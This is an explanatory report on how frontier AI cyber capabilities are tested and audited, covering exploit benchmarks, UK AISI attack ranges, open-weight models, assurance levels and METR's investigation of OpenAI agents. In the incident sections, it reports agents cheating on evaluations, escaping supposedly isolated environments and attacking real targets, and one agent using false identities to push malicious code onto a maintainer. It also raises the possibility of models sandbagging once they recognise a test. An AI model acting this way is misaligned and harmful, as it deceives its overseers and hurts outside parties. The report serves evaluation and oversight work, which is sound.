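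Limits on effort also matter. ExploitBench limits turns but not spending, so an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped the other models much, since many of those models' failed attempts ended with turns to spare. With OpenAI's own programming tool, GPT-5.5 did exploit one of the 41 flaws.

The ExploitGym scores also look low partly because some of the tasks are impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

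### Who ran the tests, and who can repeat them

Anthropic was closely involved in both tests. Cheng and colleagues explain in the company's 22 May post that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. University researchers designed that benchmark, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also worked on Anthropic's April announcement.

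Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts on ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of adjusted instructions. Scoring also differed, because two AI judges decided whether an exploit had used the intended flaw for most models, with people resolving disagreements, while Anthropic's runs had only a Claude judge. When the researchers compared that judge with human experts, it was right in 56 of 58 cases. In the other two, it accepted an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. These differences are probably too small to explain a lead of 157 to 15, but they could matter more in the comparison with GPT-5.5.

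Outsiders can rerun ExploitBench on models they can access, because Lee and Brumley released the code, the software environments and the transcripts for public models. Epoch AI did not find Mythos Preview's runs in the published data, so it had to take the model's scores from the benchmark's website. ExploitGym's environments are also reproducible, but a model's safeguards can prevent a fair test. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. Wang and colleagues could measure its ability only because OpenAI had given them special access.

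Anthropic has also released an updated version of its own SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal simulated funds from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In this test, the model must find the flaw itself. The test uses 12 real attacks that became public after the models' training data ended, which reduces the chance that a model has memorized the answer. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next best model Anthropic tested.

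### When other models catch up

A claim about a restricted model becomes easier to test when a similar model goes on sale. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, lists the scores in OpenAI's table as 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for the newer Mythos 5.

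These figures also come from a developer, but outsiders with suitable access can check Sol's score on the public benchmark. Confirming it would show that a model can reach this level under the test's rules, which would make Anthropic's claim more plausible. It would not show that Mythos Preview itself reached this level in April. Sol's score also suggests that any lead Mythos Preview had over other companies' models on this test lasted only a few months.

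Newer models can also help show which abilities are really new. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities Sol found, and Irregular concluded that the ability already existed in the previous generation. This fits the argument that discovery has improved less abruptly than exploit-writing. However, GPT-5.5 is too close in age to Mythos Preview to show what models could do before it.

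Later tests have to compare against the right version of a model. Epoch AI found that some people had judged Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5 because they were looking at scores from an early internal version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing members received in April was much stronger.

Old flaws also become less useful for testing, because newer models may have been trained on the answers. Anthropic has published a detailed explanation of the OpenBSD flaw, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation on ExploitBench. A new model's score on old flaws may therefore overstate its skill relative to Mythos Preview, unless the testers add flaws that could not have been in either model's training data.

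## Testing by government institutes and independent evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the few outside Anthropic who could run Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The developer decides whether such a test takes place, but the evaluator chooses the tasks, runs the model and writes the report, so the developer has much less influence over the result than over its own system card.

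### From access agreement to publication

In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which do not guarantee access to the next one. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister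 says*.

The agreement also has to settle how the evaluator will reach the model, because every outside connection gives intruders another way in. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, which found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, with no common framework for granting it. Two evaluators who report on the same model may therefore have had quite different access to it.

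The developer then supplies the model, ideally without the safeguards that would block the test, and the evaluators record which version they have. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview that spring, and the newer one completed an attack that the earlier one had failed to finish.

Evaluators prepare their own tasks and try to keep them from the developer, so that the answers do not end up in a model's training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the US government's evaluation centre, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest typically call for ten or more years of experience. AISI uses 70 of these tasks for comparisons over time.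 Only eight of the 70 are at the expert level, so the difference between complete failure and complete success on one of them changes the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

In the next stage, elicitation, the evaluators choose the model's tools, the number of attempts and the budget. They usually measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In April, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its simulated networks.

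Evaluators score a capture-the-flag task by whether the model finds the flag, but the model may find it by a shortcut that doesn't require the skill under test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the logs as well as count the flags, and AISI has released software that helps them follow what an agent did over a long run.

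The developer usually sees a draft before publication. It can point out factual mistakes, such as a wrong setting, and ask the evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker. Under rules like SecureBio's, the developer cannot remove unfavourable results. AISI tells companies how its staff got past their safeguards so that the companies can fix the weaknesses before others exploit them.

Some test results are never published. In June 2026, White House officials told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its assessments, although it continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had not resumed publishing its research. Unpublished tests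 may help officials, but nobody else can use them to check a developer's claims.

### AISI's results for Mythos Preview

AISI first tested Mythos Preview on its capture-the-flag tasks. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these tasks are an imperfect guide to real attacks because they lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI first adapted public exercises, then built its own cyber ranges. The one it used for its main result, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

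Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of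 models.

### How much ten attempts can show

The result of ten attempts depends partly on luck. If a model succeeds three times, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, is about 7% to 65%. With a true rate of 6.7%, the model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. With a true rate of 65.2%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

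| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the earlier one on The Last Ones, but this difference could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, the successes would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview had identical scores, but their true success rates could be very different.

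AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much, 42 attempts would cost about $18,000. A government institute could afford that, so the limited time evaluators have with a model may matter more than the cost.

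The wide intervals matter less for deciding whether to worry about the model. Even at a true success rate of 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures. The second assumption is less likely to hold on a network with staff watching for intruders.

More attempts on The Last Ones would measure only how well the model attacks that network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) distinguishes between predictions about similar tasks from the same set, which statistics can support, and predictions about a different setting. Ten attempts on each of ten networks would be much better evidence of general ability than 100 attempts on one.

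### Which of Anthropic's claims the tests support

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) support the claim that Mythos Preview can carry out long attacks without human help. They also support the claim that it was better than earlier models, because AISI gave Opus 4.6 the same network and budget. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access.

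The independent tests provide less support for Anthropic's statement that AI models can surpass all but the most skilled people. AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours, but this figure doesn't come from a direct comparison between experts and the model. A high score on expert tasks suggests considerable skill, but it doesn't show how many professionals would have scored higher.

AISI's tests did not check the other claims from April. AISI built The Last Ones with a sequence of vulnerabilities for the model to find, so the result does not show whether the model had discovered unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It also does not show how many thousands of serious flaws Anthropic had found, how accurate the severity ratings were, or how often the model raised false alarms. Because AISI's specialists ran the tests, the results do not show whether an engineer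 without security training could get a working attack overnight. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, so success there does not show that the model could beat well-defended systems.

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts examine Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's tests, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. These results are some of the best outside evidence that the model had improved at finding vulnerabilities, an ability that the exploit-writing tests could not measure.

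Mythos Preview's improvement over GPT-5.5 was smaller. A chart in XBOW's results shows that Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for every one it missed, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5, or roughly 92% and 88% of the flaws. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost, which supports the argument that cheaper models can compensate by searching more. Mythos Preview was weaker at judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

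### Tests that have become too easy

By May, the strongest models were doing too well on AISI's narrow tasks for the tasks to measure them properly. AISI also estimates a cyber version of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, using 80% rather than METR's 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks.

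ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours. The suite therefore cannot show whether a model that reliably completes 12-hour tasks could also complete one that takes 20 or 100 hours. AISI said that if it removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon.

Private evaluators have had the same problem. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. A vendor's claim like this deserves some caution, but it fits AISI's experience. A benchmark that every leading model passes can still establish a minimum level of ability, but not which model is better.

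### A network with stronger defences

AISI has since built harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company has separate systems for corporate work, administration and research, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and individual machines have automated protection. AISI did not deliberately leave a route to the target. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

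GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports just over five hours for the newer model, which is probably its fastest run. The median is a better guide to how long a run usually takes.

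The phrase "every completed run" doesn't specify which runs AISI excluded, if any. The success rate is still fair if AISI excluded only runs that stopped because of a technical fault in the range, but runs in which the model used up its budget should count as failures.

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on them. But a misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI intended, by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models showed they could get from there to the research systems, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools to do it. Because they did not have to complete the first stage of the planned attack, the result is not a floor for the network as AISI designed it.

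The defences were also incomplete. AISI switched off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on its simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. Zero Energy only partly met AISI's plan for defended ranges because it had no security team, human or automated, to investigate alerts and respond. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services.

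Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the range's design, said the result was neither proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both can be true because many real networks have weaker defences than Zero Energy.

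The published results compare only OpenAI's models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concluded from these results that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the comparison relies on results from two different networks. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which would allow a direct comparison.

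### Why failure does not prove inability

A model that fails a test might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. AISI found that raising the limits on computing power changed the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. In a test called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. That many tokens cost less than $100 at Opus prices, and a criminal group could spend far more.

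AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra for only a short time, which limited its tests. Short access makes it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities, but evaluators can also fall short when access is unlimited. In a study of models that anyone can download, AISI did not tune its tools to the models and said it had probably slightly underestimated what they could do.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI once ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on the institute's research platform, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model is unaware of a test, which makes sandbagging harder to rule out. The case doesn't show that any model has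 used such clues to hide a dangerous ability.

A consistent pattern of failures can be hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

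The difficulty labels are a poor guide to what these models find difficult. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The Elite challenges may therefore not have been beyond both models, and OpenAI's own experts had more success with Astra on a browser and an operating system. The Elite result is useful evidence of performance on Irregular's targets within its budget, but weak evidence of what Astra cannot do.

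When a model fails a test, evaluators can learn more by increasing the budget until the scores stop rising and by reading the logs to see whether the model met the same obstacle every time. They can also remove that obstacle and test the remaining steps separately. Mythos Preview first got stuck in the office network on the Cooling Tower range, but the next version of the model completed the range.

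### Models that anyone can download

The developer of a closed model controls access because it keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, on its own servers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included open-weight models in the institute's remit from the start. AISI and its US counterpart can test these models after release without the developer's permission, for as long as they like, and publish their results without showing the developer a draft. Other evaluators can later test the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

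Safeguards are less of an obstacle to evaluators when a model's weights are open. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. An evaluator with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. With a closed model, the developer would have to do this or permit it.

AISI tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on its 70 comparison tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with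 six to ten months through most of 2025. It considered the range results weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks.

The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model. An evaluator could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which would help with small sample sizes.

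If the four-to-seven-month gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open models of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In July, AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, whose developer had announced it would release the weights. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

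Independent evaluators have the most freedom when testing open models, but they also have the least influence over the release of those models. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so a test that finds a dangerous ability after release comes too late to prevent misuse. Users can also retrain the model or give it better tools, which may make it more capable than the version AISI tested.

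### When tests reached real systems

To get realistic results, an evaluator has to give the model realistic tools, which can put outsiders at risk. In 2026, several cyber evaluations affected systems outside the test.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a single evaluation 122 times with seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse and given the agents live internet access so that they could find tools, as a real attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took action against real targets outside the range, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

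In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI said the most serious attempts had failed, although some other actions had limited real effects.

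In another case, Irregular ran a test environment for OpenAI in which the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. GPT-5.6 Sol then broke into a real website that it apparently took for part of the exercise, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

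The incidents had different causes. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and they misused it, whereas Irregular's environment was open by mistake. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Better checks on network settings would help prevent Irregular's problem, but would not stop an agent from misusing access it is meant to have.

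AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that the institute could resume most evaluation activity. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments.

Because of these controls, an agent may do worse in a test than in an actual attack, where it could use the whole internet rather than a few approved sites. AISI can reduce this problem by putting copies of useful tools inside the range. Simulating the outside world also lets it study harmful behaviour without involving real people. In September, it used such simulations to test whether models would attack software suppliers without being instructed to, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier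 OpenAI models.

On 16 October, three US agencies (CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) also published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, testing the controls before use, and preserving the model and the test environment when an incident occurs so that investigators can examine them.

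### Tracing a faulty set-up

A fault in a test environment can also make the results wrong. A model with unintended internet access may look up an answer, and a badly configured network may be easier to attack than the evaluator thought. If the evaluator discovers the fault months later, it needs to know which of its published scores came from the affected set-up. Otherwise it has to withdraw all of them or leave readers unsure which ones are affected.

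A commentary in SC Media, a security news outlet, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would identify the version of the test environment, the network access in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and where the logs are stored. The commentary is mainly about companies that buy security tests, and recommends that their contracts give them two further rights. The evaluator would have to tell a customer about a serious fault in any environment used for that customer's tests, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The customer could also ask the evaluator to check the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration.

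Because Anthropic had kept its logs, it could search 141,000 old runs for a problem that nobody had noticed at the time. Without them, it could only have guessed how many runs were affected. Irregular traced the problems its customers disclosed to the same issue in one evaluation scenario, which suggests that a single fault can affect several companies' tests at once.

Detailed logs of successful attacks are dangerous, and storing them makes an evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. The evaluator can keep the full logs in secure storage and share only the short record, which would be enough for a customer or reader to determine whether a fault affected a particular result.

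The record also has to describe the actual test environment. In Irregular's case, a note that the test had no internet access would have repeated the mistake. A better method is for the evaluator's software to try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and record the result. If the attempt succeeds in a test that should be isolated, the software can stop the run before the model starts.

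## Auditors' access and independence

Tests like those of Britain's AI Security Institute can show what a model did under certain conditions, but not whether the developer omitted bad results from its own report or has a stronger model it has not mentioned. To find out, an auditor needs material that only the developer holds. The developer usually decides who sees that material and may also pay the people who examine it.

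### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only query a model cannot examine it thoroughly. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had until then relied mainly on queries.

With black-box access, an auditor writes prompts and reads the answers. This can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since nobody can try every possible prompt. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to behave well on it without fixing the underlying problem. And the auditor cannot study the model separately from its filters. If a request for an exploit gets no answer, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked it. This matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

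Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor trying to get past a refusal can then see which prompt changes make the model more likely to comply, even while it refuses.

White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights. This lets an auditor calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect, which is far more efficient than guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed these attacks on an open model and then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

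An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough to reveal what it is able to do. Studying the model's internal signals may provide evidence that no set of answers could. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters its users' political views. If a program could not tell from the model's internal signals whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against flattery than a set of neutral answers. They acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

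The fourth kind, outside-the-box access, covers documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Auditors can use it to find out what the developer has already tested and then test other things. It may be the most useful kind for checking security claims. An auditor with the weights but no records could measure a model's success rate again, but could not find out whether the company had left 50 failed attempts out of its announcement.

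*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. It argues that queries produce evidence about the system under audit and show how it would behave in practice. Auditors can repeat them easily, use the same methods on any company's model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not sufficient. Even an auditor with full records should run the model, since the records may describe a different version.

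### Four levels of assurance

An audit's value also depends on how long it lasts and how much the auditors accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues combine these two factors with access in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditors assume | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks, at most a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Limited |
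| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some internal signals, samples of test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Moderate |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The weights of every model, training data, internal messages on safety, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | High |
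| AAL-4 | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Very high |

AAL-1 auditors can report that they found no glaring problems with one system. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they can detect negligence and selective reporting in the areas they sample. AAL-3 auditors should catch most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

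In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that had produced a system within three months of the best during the previous year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but they thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

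The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one system can still mislead. A developer may protect its public model well while its staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. The developer may also give the model new tools after the audit. Or it may guard its product carefully but store the weights where a thief could reach them.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain work if developers accepted the recommendations. The scale is still useful to a sceptical reader because it requires auditors to state what they took on trust.

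### Checking that a model is below a cyber threshold

A developer might announce that its new model is below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which would let it sell the model with ordinary safeguards.

An AAL-1 auditor might have three weeks to switch off the model's filters, run its own hacking tests and read an overview of the safeguards. If the tests found nothing, it could report that three weeks of evaluation had produced no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss an ability that takes skilled people months to bring out, and it would have to take the developer's word that no stronger version existed.

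At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests and compare the results with the announcement. It would look for sandbagging using the model's internal signals, and compare statistical patterns in the answers to check that customers are using the version the auditor tested.

An auditor who repeats a random sample of the developer's tests is more likely to detect misreporting if it is widespread. Suppose the developer ran 40 tests and misreported ten of them. An auditor who repeats eight tests, chosen at random, has a 92% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer misreported only two, the chance is 36%. An AAL-2 audit is therefore good at finding general carelessness but could easily miss one or two deliberately misreported results. These figures assume that the auditor has a complete list of tests.

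An AAL-3 auditor could check the list against records of the company's computing use. A secret test or an undisclosed model would leave computing time that the company could not explain. The auditor could also retrain the model on hacking tasks to look for hidden ability. At AAL-4, the auditor would check the logs and hardware for tampering, in case the company had falsified those records.

Even an AAL-4 audit would not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a completely honest developer may not know what its model could do with better tools. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Here, the auditor would state which tools and computing budget it had used, and the finding would lapse if the developer later gave the model much better tools or a much larger budget.

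If a threshold is worded vaguely, an auditor may confirm every test result and still disagree with the developer about whether the model has crossed it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own criteria as well as check the company's.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine records that companies rarely share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

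OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for METR. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the final visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent in the exercise that had used the main message board. METR revised and expanded its report considerably after each return visit. Under the original plan, METR would have had to rely on the much smaller set that the company had picked.

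METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages in the period, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Any auditor with two sets of records can use this method to check one for gaps, but it would not detect the removal of the same events from both. METR saw no sign of such removal, but it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

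METR could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. It could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR's findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved, but they do not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

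Most transcripts ran to many hundreds of pages or more, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Some of the agents in the attack had been copies of Sol. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR could check only part of it. METR found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

Relying on the developer's model in this way makes an auditor less independent, even if no money changes hands. In a future investigation, the auditor could repeat part of the analysis with an open-weight model and see whether the two models disagreed. If the open-weight model ran on the developer's computers, the records would not have to leave the company.

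METR's access does not fit neatly on the AAL scale. The logs and interviews resemble AAL-2, but six days is much less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1 or the 20 business days in AEF-1, the standard for evaluators. Investigating one incident may take less time than evaluating a whole model, but METR's repeated revisions suggest that two days would have been far too few.

A standard like AEF-1 can help evaluators negotiate, because they can point to a minimum they did not invent for that negotiation. But the standard is voluntary, so developers can ignore it, as OpenAI showed when it gave SecureBio four working days. Evaluators would have more influence if they all refused to work below the minimum, or at least stated in their reports how far the developer had fallen short.

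### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. This gave METR less reason to favor OpenAI than a fee would have, since METR spent all of it on the investigation. But OpenAI still decided how much analysis METR could do. At METR's request, OpenAI raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

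OpenAI also chose whom to invite, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the security test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that it had, because many of the tasks are impossible and agents that received one looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable and the answer is useful, but asking it also directed some attention away from OpenAI, which had not designed the test.

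OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, except for the general scope and terms of METR's work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. Under SecureBio's rules, by contrast, a developer may request the removal of only confidential business information.

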